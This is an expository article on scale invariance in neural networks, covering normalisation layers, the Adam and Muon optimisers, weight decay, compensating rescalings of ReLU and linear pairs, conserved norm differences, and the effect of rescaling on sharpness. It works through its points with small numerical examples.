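# Scale invariance of neural networks and why relative weight changes matter more than absolute ones

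## Background: weights, normalisation and the size of an update

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps. In most modern networks, multiplying some of the weights by a positive constant, alone or with a matching change elsewhere, does not change the output. This property, called scale invariance, makes it harder to say how large a training step is.

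The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = a·b·x. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function because both products equal 1. Adding 0.1 to each weight makes the products differ. The first becomes 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the second becomes 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02. Increasing each weight by 10% instead gives a product of 1.21 in both cases.

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, use the same two-weight function to introduce their measure of change. If the weights change by Δa and Δb, the output changes, as a fraction of its old value, by at most

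(1 + |Δa|/|a|) · (1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1.

This bound depends only on ratios. For a = 10, b = 0.1 and an increase of 0.1 in each, it equals 1.01 × 2 − 1 = 1.02, which is exactly the rise in ab from 1 to 2.02. Nearly all of that rise comes from b, which doubled, while a grew by only 1%.

Real networks are harder to understand than the small example. *MeqMuon* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026) puts the language model Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in matrices with nonlinear operations in between. As in the small example, we can ask which of these weights can be rescaled without changing the output, and whether the size of a step relative to the weights predicts its effect better than its absolute size does. Scale invariance here concerns the size of weights. It is distinct from the ability to recognise an object at any size in an image, and from scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate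 a model's performance to its size, data and computing power.

### Layers, ReLU and residual connections

A basic layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and then applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result. Stacking layers gives the recursion

h_l = φ(W_l · h_{l−1}), with h_0 = x.

Each row of W holds the incoming weights of one output feature, or neuron, and each column holds the weights that multiply one input feature. The entries of Wx are the summed inputs. Many layers add a learnable constant, the bias, to each summed input before applying the nonlinearity.

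A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive constant c, ReLU(c·x) = c·ReLU(x). This property, called positive homogeneity of degree one, allows a positive constant to pass through the nonlinearity from one layer to the next. The older sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), flattens out for large inputs and lacks this property.

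Deep networks usually contain residual connections as well. In the form that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defines, a group of layers F computes a correction to its input, and the network adds the two:

y = F(x) + x.

The shortcut that carries x has no weights, so multiplying the output of F by a constant changes how much F contributes to the sum relative to x, not just the size of the sum.

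### Normalisation layers and their gains

Summed inputs can grow or shrink by large factors as training changes the weights. A normalisation layer counters this by dividing them by a measure of their own size. The version in Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), *Batch Normalization*, handles each feature separately. It takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the summed input a over a minibatch, the small sample of training examples behind one training step, and outputs

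y = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

The small constant ε keeps the division numerically stable. The learnable multiplier γ is the feature's gain, and β is a learnable shift. Without them, every feature would leave the layer with mean zero and variance one, whatever the task required. After training, fixed averages over the training data replace the minibatch statistics, so the output for one example no longer depends on the other examples in the batch.

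On ImageNet image classification, Ioffe and Szegedy's baseline network reached 72.2% accuracy after 31 million steps. With batch normalisation, a learning rate five times higher and several other changes to the training recipe, it reached the same accuracy in 2.1 million steps. When they raised the baseline's learning rate by the same factor, its weights overflowed the computer's number range. They thought the normalised network could tolerate the higher rate partly because the scale of W no longer affects the layer's output.

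Batch normalisation ties each example to the rest of its minibatch, which is awkward for very small batches and for sequences of varying length. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept the shape of the formula but computed the statistics over the H features of one layer, for one example at a time:

μ = (1/H) · Σ a_i, σ² = (1/H) · Σ (a_i − μ)².

Each example now has its own mean and divisor, which all features in the layer share. Each feature still has its own gain and shift.

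Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, removed the mean as well. Their hypothesis was that layer normalisation owes its success to the division and that the subtraction contributes little. RMS normalisation accordingly divides by the root mean square alone:

y_i = g_i · a_i / RMS(a), RMS(a) = √((1/n) · Σ a_i²).

Here n is the number of features and g_i is the gain, which starts at 1. Across translation, image classification and other tasks, quality was comparable to layer normalisation and running time fell by between 7% and 64%. These results support the hypothesis, at least for the models tested.

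With gains of 1, and ignoring ε, RMS normalisation turns the summed inputs (3, 4) into roughly (0.85, 1.13). It turns (30, 40) into the same pair, so multiplying the preceding W by ten would not change the normalised output. The size of the output depends on the gains. A lemma in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that every output of RMS normalisation lies on an ellipsoid centred at the origin, whose shape is determined by the gains alone.

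### Two norms for a matrix

To compare a weight change with the weights themselves, we need a measure of size for both. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the length of the matrix written out as one long vector. Below, a block is a group of weights treated as a unit, usually a whole matrix but sometimes one row of it. The weight norm of a block is its Frobenius norm unless stated otherwise. The relative update is the norm of a weight change divided by the norm of the weights it changes.

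The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Any matrix can be written as a product PΣQᵀ, called its singular value decomposition, where the columns of P and Q are perpendicular directions and the diagonal entries of Σ are the stretch factors along them, called singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

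A matrix's Frobenius and spectral norms can differ widely. The 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is √1024 = 32. A matrix of the same shape with a single nonzero singular value of 32 has the same Frobenius norm but can stretch a vector 32-fold. An update with a small Frobenius norm can therefore be spread over many directions or concentrated in one.

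### How SGD, Adam and Muon form a step

Training lowers a loss L, a number that measures the error of the network's outputs. The gradient g collects the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves the weights against it,

W ← W − η·g,

where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates g from one minibatch, and practitioners often smooth the estimate with momentum, a running accumulation of past gradients. The length of a plain SGD step is η times the norm of the gradient, so a gradient twice as large gives a step twice as long.

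Gradient descent penalises the absolute size of a weight change. As Bernstein and colleagues recall, each step exactly minimises a linear approximation to the loss plus a penalty of ‖ΔW‖²/(2η), where ΔW is the change in the weights and η is the learning rate. A change of length 0.1 therefore incurs the same penalty whether the weights have norm 1 or norm 100.

In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent has worse consequences than adding equal amounts to both weights. The slope with respect to a is proportional to b, and the slope with respect to b is proportional to a, so the smaller weight receives the larger update. Suppose that one step from a = b = 1 adds 0.1 to each weight. With the same data and learning rate, a step from a = 10, b = 0.1 adds 0.01 to a and 1 to b. The product rises from 1 to 10.01 × 1.1 = 11.011, compared with 1.21 from the balanced start.

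The optimiser Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), *Adam*, removes the dependence on gradient size. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, corrects both for having started at zero, and moves the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε).

If every gradient becomes c times larger, m and √v both grow by the factor c, so their ratio stays the same apart from the effect of the tiny ε. Each weight therefore usually moves by at most about η per step. However, with Kingma and Ba's default averaging rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a weight whose gradient has long been zero can move about 3.2η when its gradient becomes nonzero. Noisy gradients that keep changing sign shorten the step because they partly cancel in m but not in v. On Adam's first step, the ratio is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so in the two-weight example a learning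 rate of 0.1 reproduces the equal additions that led to 1.21 and 2.02.

Muon (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) updates each weight matrix in the hidden layers as a whole. It accumulates gradients into a momentum matrix B, with singular value decomposition PΣQᵀ, and uses PQᵀ as the direction of the step. This sets all the nonzero singular values of the update to one. Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so implementations approximate PQᵀ with about five rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which applies a matrix polynomial. A variant of Adam updates the token embeddings, output layer, gains and biases.

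Muon is now in use at the largest scales. Shi and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 among the language models that Muon has trained. For such runs Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, added a scale factor, so that a matrix with m rows and n columns moves by

−η · ρ · √max(m, n) · PQᵀ.

A full-rank PQᵀ has Frobenius norm √min(m, n). Multiplying by √max(m, n) makes the norm √(m·n), so the entries of the step have root mean square η·ρ for a matrix of any shape. Kimi K2 used ρ = 0.2 and DeepSeek-V4 used 0.18, which roughly match the typical size of Adam's updates.

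For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, η = 0.001 and ρ = 0.2 give a step with a Frobenius norm of about 0.2, regardless of the gradient's size, whereas an SGD step scales with the gradient. If the entries of W have a root mean square of 0.02, the weight norm is about 20 and the relative update is 1%. If the weights double in size while the learning rate stays the same, the relative update falls to 0.5%. Adam behaves in much the same way. Both are normalised-update optimisers, meaning that the learning rate almost entirely determines the length of the step and the gradient mainly determines its direction.

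Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, describes each of these rules as choosing the direction that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of size one. The rules differ in how they measure size. Using Euclidean length gives the gradient scaled to length one. Limiting the largest single entry gives the signs of the gradient. Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale*, obtain this sign rule as a limiting case of RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, when the average of squared gradients covers only the latest step. Limiting the spectral norm gives Muon's PQᵀ. All these limits apply only to the step and do not depend on the size of the existing weights.

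### Decoupled weight decay

Most training recipes also pull the weights towards zero. The traditional method, L2 regularisation, adds a multiple of the squared weight norm to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that under plain SGD this is equivalent to shrinking all weights by a fixed fraction per step, if the coefficient is adjusted to the learning rate. The equivalence fails under Adam because the gradient of the penalty is added to the gradient of the loss before the division by √v, so weights with large gradients shrink proportionally less than others.

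Their remedy applies the shrinkage separately from the gradient update. In the form now common for language models,

W ← (1 − η·λ) · W − η·u,

where u is the direction from Adam or Muon and λ is the decay coefficient. Adam with this change goes by the name AdamW. In Loshchilov and Hutter's image-recognition experiments it lowered the test error by 15% in relative terms compared with Adam and L2 regularisation.

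The fraction η·λ is small. Shi and colleagues train with λ = 0.1, which at a learning rate of 0.001 removes one part in ten thousand of each weight per step. Over 10,000 steps without gradient updates, that would still shrink the weights to about 37% of their original size. Decay can therefore be a main influence on weight norms, and so on relative updates, in a long training run.

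## Scaling weights that feed a normalisation layer

A block of weights is scale-invariant if multiplying it by any positive constant, and changing nothing else, leaves the network's output the same. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, define the property through the loss. If w is the block and θ stands for all other parameters, w is scale-invariant when

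F(c·w, θ) = F(w, θ) for every c > 0.

Weights that feed directly into a normalisation layer have this property. Let a = Wx be the summed inputs, μ the mean that the layer subtracts (zero for RMS normalisation) and σ the measure of size by which it divides. Multiplying W by c multiplies every summed input by c, so μ and σ also become c times larger. Ignoring the small constant ε,

Norm(cWx) = (c·a − c·μ) / (c·σ) = (a − μ) / σ = Norm(Wx).

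The identity goes back to Ioffe and Szegedy's original work on batch normalisation. It holds only for positive scalars, although they wrote it for any scalar. The divisor is never negative, so multiplying W by −1 flips the sign of the result, and multiplying W by zero gives zero divided by zero.

The gain, the shift and the nonlinearity all come after the division, so their inputs stay the same. The proof therefore holds without positive homogeneity, for a sigmoid as well as for ReLU. It assumes that the summed inputs affect the loss only through the normalisation layer, and Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi state this condition explicitly in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023). If a residual connection adds x to Wx before the normalisation, scaling W alone changes the proportions of x and Wx in the sum. Ba and colleagues point out that normalising only the input to a weight matrix does not make the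 matrix scale-invariant, because nothing afterwards divides out its size.

A scale-invariant block of weights affects the output only through its direction, w/‖w‖. Batch normalisation makes nearly all the weights in some networks scale-invariant. In *AdamP*, Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020) report that 95.5% of the parameters are scale-invariant in the image classifier ResNet18, and 91.8% in the deeper ResNet50.

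### Single rows and whole matrices

Rows of W whose outputs share a divisor must be multiplied by the same constant to leave the normalised output unchanged. Batch normalisation uses a separate divisor for each feature, and each feature has its own row of W, so every row can be multiplied by a different constant. A matrix with 1,024 rows therefore has 1,024 scales that do not affect the output. The same holds for each filter in a convolutional network, where a filter is the small set of weights that produces one feature at every position of an image.

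Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation divide all features of an example by the same number, so a scale factor cancels only if it applies to the whole weight matrix. Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) and the input is (1, 1). The summed inputs are 3 and 4, which RMS normalisation turns into 0.85 and 1.13, as in the earlier example. Doubling only the first row gives 6 and 4, which normalise to 1.18 and 0.78. The second output falls by 31% even though its weights did not change, because doubling the first row raised the shared divisor. With layer normalisation, the same change turns the outputs from (−1, 1) into (1, −1).

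Group normalisation lies between layer normalisation and batch normalisation. It splits the features into groups and normalises each group separately, so each group of rows in the weight matrix can be scaled by its own positive constant without changing the normalised output.

These differences determine which block of weights a relative update should be measured over. Suppose a matrix has two rows with norms 10 and 0.1, and a step changes each row by 0.1. The relative update of the whole matrix is 1.4%. Under batch normalisation this figure is misleading, because the second row has changed by 100% of its length and its small norm does not reduce its effect on the output. Under layer normalisation, the ratio between the row norms affects the function, and a row that is small compared with the others contributes little to the normalised output before the gains are applied. Heo and colleagues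 therefore let their optimiser treat weights either row by row or layer by layer.

### Biases, stored averages and the constant ε

The proof applies to an idealised layer. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, lists biases, weight decay, residual connections and the unnormalised last layer as reasons real networks are only approximately scale-invariant.

A bias before batch normalisation has no effect on the output, because it adds the same number to a feature for every example in the minibatch and subtracting the mean removes it. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore left it out and relied on the learnable shift after the normalisation. Layer normalisation takes its mean across features, which usually have different biases, so it removes only the part of the bias that all features share. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026), which studies large regions of weight space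 where a network's outputs stay constant, uses such shared shifts before layer normalisation as an example. RMS normalisation doesn't subtract a mean, so it keeps the whole bias.

Whatever part of the bias remains makes the output depend on the scale of W. With summed inputs (3, 4) and a bias of (1, 0), RMS normalisation receives (4, 4) and returns (1, 1). Multiplying W by ten changes what it receives to (31, 40), which normalises to about (0.87, 1.12), because the bias is now smaller relative to the summed inputs. Multiplying the bias by ten as well restores (1, 1), so W and the bias together form the scale-invariant block.

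Leaving the bias out is simpler. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do this in networks with layer normalisation, reasoning that the learnable shifts make biases redundant. A bias before the layer is not exactly equivalent to a learnable shift, because it also changes the divisor, but without the bias, W alone is scale-invariant. Lyle and colleagues then periodically reset the weights to their initial norm during training.

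Scale invariance also fails for batch normalisation after training, when it uses a stored mean and variance. Multiplying W by c then multiplies the summed inputs by c but leaves the stored values unchanged, so the output changes. Keeping the output the same requires also multiplying the stored mean by c and the stored variance by c², or recomputing both from data. Layer and RMS normalisation avoid this problem because they compute their statistics anew for each input.

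The constant ε affects all these methods. As *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) notes for batch normalisation, multiplying the summed inputs by c has the same effect as keeping them and replacing ε with ε/c². Scaling the weights by c therefore multiplies the normalised output by

√(σ² + ε) / √(σ² + ε/c²).

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, scaling the weights by 0.01 raises the second ε term to 0.1. The factor is then about 1/√1.1 = 0.953, so the output shrinks by about 5%. Scaling by 0.001 shrinks it by 70%, while scaling by 100 raises it by only 0.0005%. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves that layer normalisation with nonzero gains is invariant to scaling by every positive c only if ε is exactly zero. Adding the same number to all summed inputs has no effect at any ε.

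The effect of ε depends on its size relative to a feature's variance. If both are 0.00001, halving the weights shrinks the output by 37%. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses a scaled version of the ratio σ²/ε as an indicator of when ε starts to dominate a layer. Arora and colleagues need exact invariance for their proofs, so they multiply ε by ‖w‖². Scaling the weights by c then multiplies both terms under the square root by c². They expect the original ε to matter only in extreme cases, because the variance is usually large.

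### Weight normalisation

The invariance can also come from the way a network stores its weights, without any normalisation of its features. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, write each row of a weight matrix as

w = g · v / ‖v‖,

and train the number g and the vector v in place of w. The norm of w is g, and its direction is that of v. For g = 2, both v = (3, 4) and v = (30, 40) give w = (1.2, 1.6). A row of k weights now has k + 1 parameters, and the length of v is the superfluous one. The vector v is exactly scale-invariant, with no minibatch and no ε involved.

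Salimans and Kingma wanted batch normalisation's faster training without its dependence on other examples in the minibatch. Earlier methods took an ordinary gradient step in w and then rescaled the result. Weight normalisation instead computes gradients with respect to g and v, so it differentiates through the division by ‖v‖.

Batch normalisation and weight normalisation are equivalent if a network has a single layer and its input features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The standard deviation of v·x, which batch normalisation divides by, then equals ‖v‖, which weight normalisation divides by. Deeper layers rarely receive such inputs, and weight normalisation does not hold their features at a fixed scale. Salimans and Kingma compensate at the start of training by passing one minibatch through the network and choosing g and the bias so that each feature has mean zero and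 variance one.

Salimans and Kingma compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Networks trained much faster with weight or batch normalisation than with the standard parameters. After 200 passes through the data, the test error was 8.46% with weight normalisation, 8.43% with standard parameters and 8.05% with batch normalisation. Storing the weights in a scale-invariant form made optimisation faster but did not improve the final accuracy. Salimans and Kingma suggest that noise from the minibatch statistics helps batch normalisation to generalise. Weight normalisation combined with subtraction of the minibatch mean reached a test error of 7.31%.

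The methods also differ in how they respond to changes other than scaling the weights. The table below shows which changes leave a layer's normalised output the same, ignoring ε. It combines the results of Ba and colleagues with the entry Zhang and Sennrich added for RMS normalisation.

| Method | Scale one row | Scale the whole matrix | Add one vector to every row | Scale all inputs together | Scale one input alone |
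|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Weight normalisation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Layer normalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RMS normalisation | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Under every method, scaling the whole weight matrix leaves the normalised output unchanged. Only weight normalisation preserves the scale of the data, because its divisor depends on the weights alone.

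### Why an L2 penalty cannot limit the function

The traditional purpose of an L2 penalty, λ‖w‖², is to favour simpler functions. In the model f(x) = w·x this makes sense. Halving w halves every prediction, so training has to weigh a smaller penalty against a worse fit. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, observed that normalisation removes this trade-off. If L is the loss without the penalty and w is scale-invariant, then for any α > 0

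L(α·w) + λ‖α·w‖² = L(w) + λ·α²·‖w‖².

Setting α = 0.1 cuts the penalty to 1% of its value without changing any prediction. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as desired. The network can therefore compute any of its possible functions, however complicated, with almost no penalty, so the choice of λ cannot make one function preferable to another. The penalised loss has no minimum, because shrinking the weights always lowers it.

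With a nonzero ε the argument is only approximate, but the weights can shrink a lot before the normalised output changes much. In the earlier example, scaling the weights by 0.01 divided the penalty by 10,000 but shrank the normalised output by only about 5%.

The argument covers only scale-invariant blocks. A penalty on an unnormalised last layer, or on the last layer's gains, can still restrict the function. In ReLU networks, penalising most other gains does not restrict it, since later layers can absorb their scale.

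It also concerns only which functions the penalised loss favours, not how the penalty affects training. Ioffe and Szegedy had already found that reducing the L2 penalty fivefold improved their normalised network's accuracy on held-out images. By van Laarhoven's argument, that gain cannot have come from allowing the normalised layers more complex functions. Van Laarhoven's explanation is that the penalty changes the weight norm, which changes the effective learning rate.

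Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a batch-normalised network of four convolutional layers, varying the learning rate and λ. In ordinary training, both affected the test error. Resetting the weight norm to 1 after every step almost eliminated the influence of λ, except at large values, where the penalty made up a significant part of each update. This is strong evidence that the penalty had been acting through the weight norm, at least in this small network.

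Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019) also conclude in *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* that L2 weight decay has no regularising effect on such weights. They criticise van Laarhoven's analysis of gradients for treating the mean and standard deviation as constants, although training normally differentiates through both. This criticism does not affect the argument about the penalty, because that argument compares only values of the loss.

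Chiley and colleagues also conclude from the invariance that a weight change affects learning only through its ratio to the weight norm, because w + Δw and c·w + c·Δw point in the same direction and so give the same function. For example, a change of length 0.1 to a scale-invariant block of norm 1 has the same effect as a change of length 10, in the same direction, to the same block scaled up to norm 100.

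## Scaling two blocks against each other: gains, ReLU and linear pairs

The scale of weights that do not feed a normalisation layer usually affects the output. In the two-weight function f(x) = a·b·x, doubling a doubles the output, but doubling a and halving b leaves it unchanged. This is a compensating rescaling, which multiplies one block by a positive constant c and another by 1/c, or by a matching power of c, so that the two changes cancel.

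Rescaling a scale-invariant block doesn't change the function, but in a compensating pair the function depends on the product of a and b, so their ratio can change only if their product stays fixed. A matrix between two normalisation layers has both properties, because the layer after it makes it scale-invariant and it can exchange scale with the gain of the layer before it.

### A gain and the matrix after it

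Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, write a weight matrix that follows RMS normalisation as

f(h) = W · (γ ⊙ RMSNorm(h)),

where γ holds the gains and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Replacing W with c·W and γ with γ/c leaves f unchanged. Layer normalisation also has a learnable shift, which W multiplies as well, so the shift must shrink by the same factor as the gains.

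Each feature has its own gain and its own column of W, so each gain and column pair can be rescaled by a different constant. Suppose the normalised features are (0.85, 1.13), the gains are (2, 0.5) and the matrix has the single row (3, 4). The output is 3 × 2 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.5 × 1.13 = 7.36. Gains of (1, 1) and a row of (6, 2) give the same function, but the norm of the row rises from 5 to about 6.3.

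Programmers use this freedom to simplify trained networks. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, moves the gains into the next matrix by default, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes. *FoldQuantVLA* (2026), which compresses robot-control models by storing numbers at low precision, instead merges extra scale factors for each feature into the gains. The merge is exact because these factors never affect the divisor.

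Wen and colleagues use the symmetry to defend an optimiser that holds the Frobenius norm of W fixed. This constraint need not limit the functions the network can represent, because a trainable gain can set the scale instead. But if several matrices take the same normalised features as input, the gain can only rescale them all by the same factor.

### ReLU neurons and other activation functions

Consider a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. It adds v·ReLU(w·x + b) to the summed inputs of the next layer. If we multiply w and b by c and divide v by c, positive homogeneity gives

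(v/c) · ReLU(c·w·x + c·b) = (v/c) · c · ReLU(w·x + b) = v · ReLU(w·x + b).

The bias has to scale with the incoming weights w. If w·x = 3, b = −2 and the outgoing weight v is 1, the ReLU unit contributes 1. Doubling w but not b, and halving v, gives ReLU(6 − 2)/2 = 2, twice the original contribution.

Each neuron can have its own constant, so a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons has 1,024 free ratios. Using the same constant for every neuron scales the layer's whole weight matrix against the next layer's. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) extends this to deeper ReLU networks. Without biases, every layer can have its own constant, as long as the constants multiply to one.

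Other activation functions may need a different power of c. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) covers functions that satisfy σ(c·t) = c^p·σ(t). For these functions, multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c^p leaves the network's output unchanged. Squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU, has p = 2. Doubling a summed input of 3 raises its output from 9 to 36, so the outgoing weights must be divided by four.

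Many common activation functions don't scale this way. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU multiplies x by its sigmoid. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, flattens out at 1 and −1. The table shows what happens when the incoming weights double and the outgoing weights halve.

| Function | Input 1, before | Input 1, after | Input −1, before | Input −1, after |
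|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.841 | 0.977 | −0.159 | −0.023 |
| SiLU | 0.731 | 0.881 | −0.269 | −0.119 |
| tanh | 0.762 | 0.482 | −0.762 | −0.482 |

When the incoming weights are doubled, no single divisor for the outgoing weights preserves GELU's contribution, because a network uses the same outgoing weights for all inputs. They would have to shrink by a factor of 2.32 for an original summed input of 1, but grow about 3.5-fold for one of −1. For tanh, the necessary divisor is 1.27 at an input of 1 and 1.98 at 0.1.

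The error is small where the function is close to a straight line through the origin. The same rescaling changes SiLU's contribution by only 0.7% at a summed input of 5, and tanh's by 1% at 0.1. A network with SiLU can also have exact compensating rescalings elsewhere, for example through the linear branch of a gated feed-forward layer.

### Two matrices with no nonlinearity between them

When a network applies a matrix A and then a matrix B with nothing in between, its output depends only on the product B·A. Scaling A up and B down is then just one of many changes that cancel. For any invertible matrix M,

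(B·M⁻¹) · (M·A) = B·A.

M can rescale, rotate or mix the intermediate features. With r of these features, M has r² entries to choose. If there were a ReLU between the matrices, we could choose only r positive constants, apart from reordering the neurons.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model with fewer resources, uses such a pair. It freezes a pretrained matrix W_0 and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W_0 + B·A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank r = 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable weights. At typical values, these weights can move in 256 independent directions without changing B·A.

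Ideally, an optimiser would make the same change to B·A whichever pair of factors represents it. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that gradient descent and Adam do not, even when the factors are simply rescaled to s·A and B/s. As in the two-weight example, each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so this rescaling divides A's gradient by s and multiplies B's by s. Keeping both relative updates the same would require the opposite scaling. Adam's steps have about the same length whatever s is, so its relative updates still depend on s.

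*AltLoRA* (2025) applies the test to every invertible M. Its optimiser passes because it projects gradients onto the column space of B, which is the same as that of B·M⁻¹. An earlier method lost this property when combined with Adam, which treats each entry separately, because M mixes the entries. Bernstein and colleagues mention an older approach for neural networks in general, which measures steps with a rescaling-invariant norm over paths through the network.

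### A conserved difference between norms

Compensating rescalings also restrict how the two norms can change during training. This is easiest to see for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move continuously against the gradient. Let W contain the incoming weights and biases of a ReLU layer, let V be the next matrix, and let g_W and g_V be their gradients. The loss L(c·W, V/c) is the same for every c, so its derivative with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives

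⟨W, g_W⟩ − ⟨V, g_V⟩ = 0,

where ⟨W, g_W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Under gradient flow, ‖W‖² changes at the rate −2⟨W, g_W⟩ and ‖V‖² at the rate −2⟨V, g_V⟩. These rates are equal, so ‖W‖² − ‖V‖² stays constant.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proved this law for each neuron separately. The squared norm of a neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights never changes, and summing over the neurons gives the law for whole matrices. The paper also proved that for a linear pair, the whole matrix A·Aᵀ − Bᵀ·B stays constant. For other rescalings, the derivation above shows that ‖W‖² − ‖γ‖² is constant for a gain vector that feeds into only one matrix, and that ‖W‖² − 2‖V‖² is constant for squared ReLU.

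In the two-weight example, a² − b² is 0 at a = b = 1 and 99.99 at a = 10, b = 0.1. If training has to raise the product from 1 to 2, gradient flow takes the balanced pair to a = b = 1.414. It takes the unbalanced pair to about a = 10.001 and b = 0.200, so the larger weight hardly moves.

Du and colleagues use the law to explain why trained layers often have similar norms. Common initialisations produce only small differences between layers, and gradient flow preserves them. If the weights then grow, the differences become small relative to the norms. But gradient flow preserves a large initial imbalance just as exactly, so it does not correct a badly scaled network.

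Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, examined how residual connections affect the law. A shortcut around both matrices doesn't change it, because the term it adds contains no weights. They also proved that, in the convolutional networks they studied, no such law exists for the last matrix of one residual block and the first matrix of the next. The shortcut adds a signal between these two matrices, so scaling one up and the other down no longer cancels out.

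Practical training takes finite steps, which break the law slightly. After one step of gradient descent, the difference between the squared norms is

‖W‖² − ‖V‖² + η² · (‖g_W‖² − ‖g_V‖²),

because the terms proportional to η cancel. The earlier step from (10, 0.1) to (10.01, 1.1) lowers a² − b² from 99.99 to 98.99. The smaller weight has the larger gradient here, so finite steps gradually reduce the imbalance.

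For SGD with bounded gradients, Marcotte and colleagues proved that the expected drift is at most proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates. They tested this on an image classifier, ResNet-18, at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005, and on a transformer that classified film reviews. In both cases the drift grew with the square of the learning rate. The ResNet runs lasted only 50 steps and used neither momentum nor weight decay, so they provide little evidence of how far the norms drift over a full training run. Du and colleagues proved a longer-term guarantee for the simpler problem of factorising a matrix. If the learning rate falls somewhat faster than 1/√t, where t is the step number, the sum of the squared learning rates is finite and the imbalance stays small throughout.

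Weight decay removes the imbalance. It adds −2λ‖W‖² to the rate of change of ‖W‖², and −2λ‖V‖² to that of ‖V‖², so under gradient flow the difference D between them follows

D(t) = D(0) · e^(−2λt).

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the same exponential decay for a more general measure of imbalance. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, 10,000 small steps leave about 13.5% of the original difference.

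An L2 penalty can restrict the function that a compensating pair computes, provided that neither block is scale-invariant by itself. With a·b = 1, the sum a² + b² is 100.01 for the unbalanced pair (10, 0.1) and 2 for the balanced pair (1, 1), and it cannot fall below 2. For a ReLU neuron, the minimum is twice the product of its incoming and outgoing weight norms, so a larger contribution to the output has a larger minimum penalty.

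The law does not hold for Adam. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the sign of its gradient. In numerical checks on two-layer linear networks, they found no conserved quantity except when each layer has a single weight, in which case |a| − |b| stays constant. This matches the earlier example, where Adam's first step added 0.1 to both weights and left their difference at 9.9.

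### Sharp minima with the same function

The best-known consequence of the ReLU rescaling concerns generalisation, a network's performance on data outside its training set. According to a long-standing hypothesis, networks generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small weight changes barely raise the loss. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, can be defined as the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance ρ of the minimum, or as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

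Dinh and colleagues showed that compensating rescalings change both measures. Multiplying W by α and dividing V by α divides the second derivatives with respect to W by α² and multiplies those with respect to V by α². For any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, some α makes the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as large as desired. The rescaled network computes the same function, so it generalises equally well.

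For the two-weight network with loss ½(a·b − 1)², the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Moving the weights a distance of 0.1 can raise the loss by up to 0.011 from (1, 1) and up to 0.50 from (10, 0.1).

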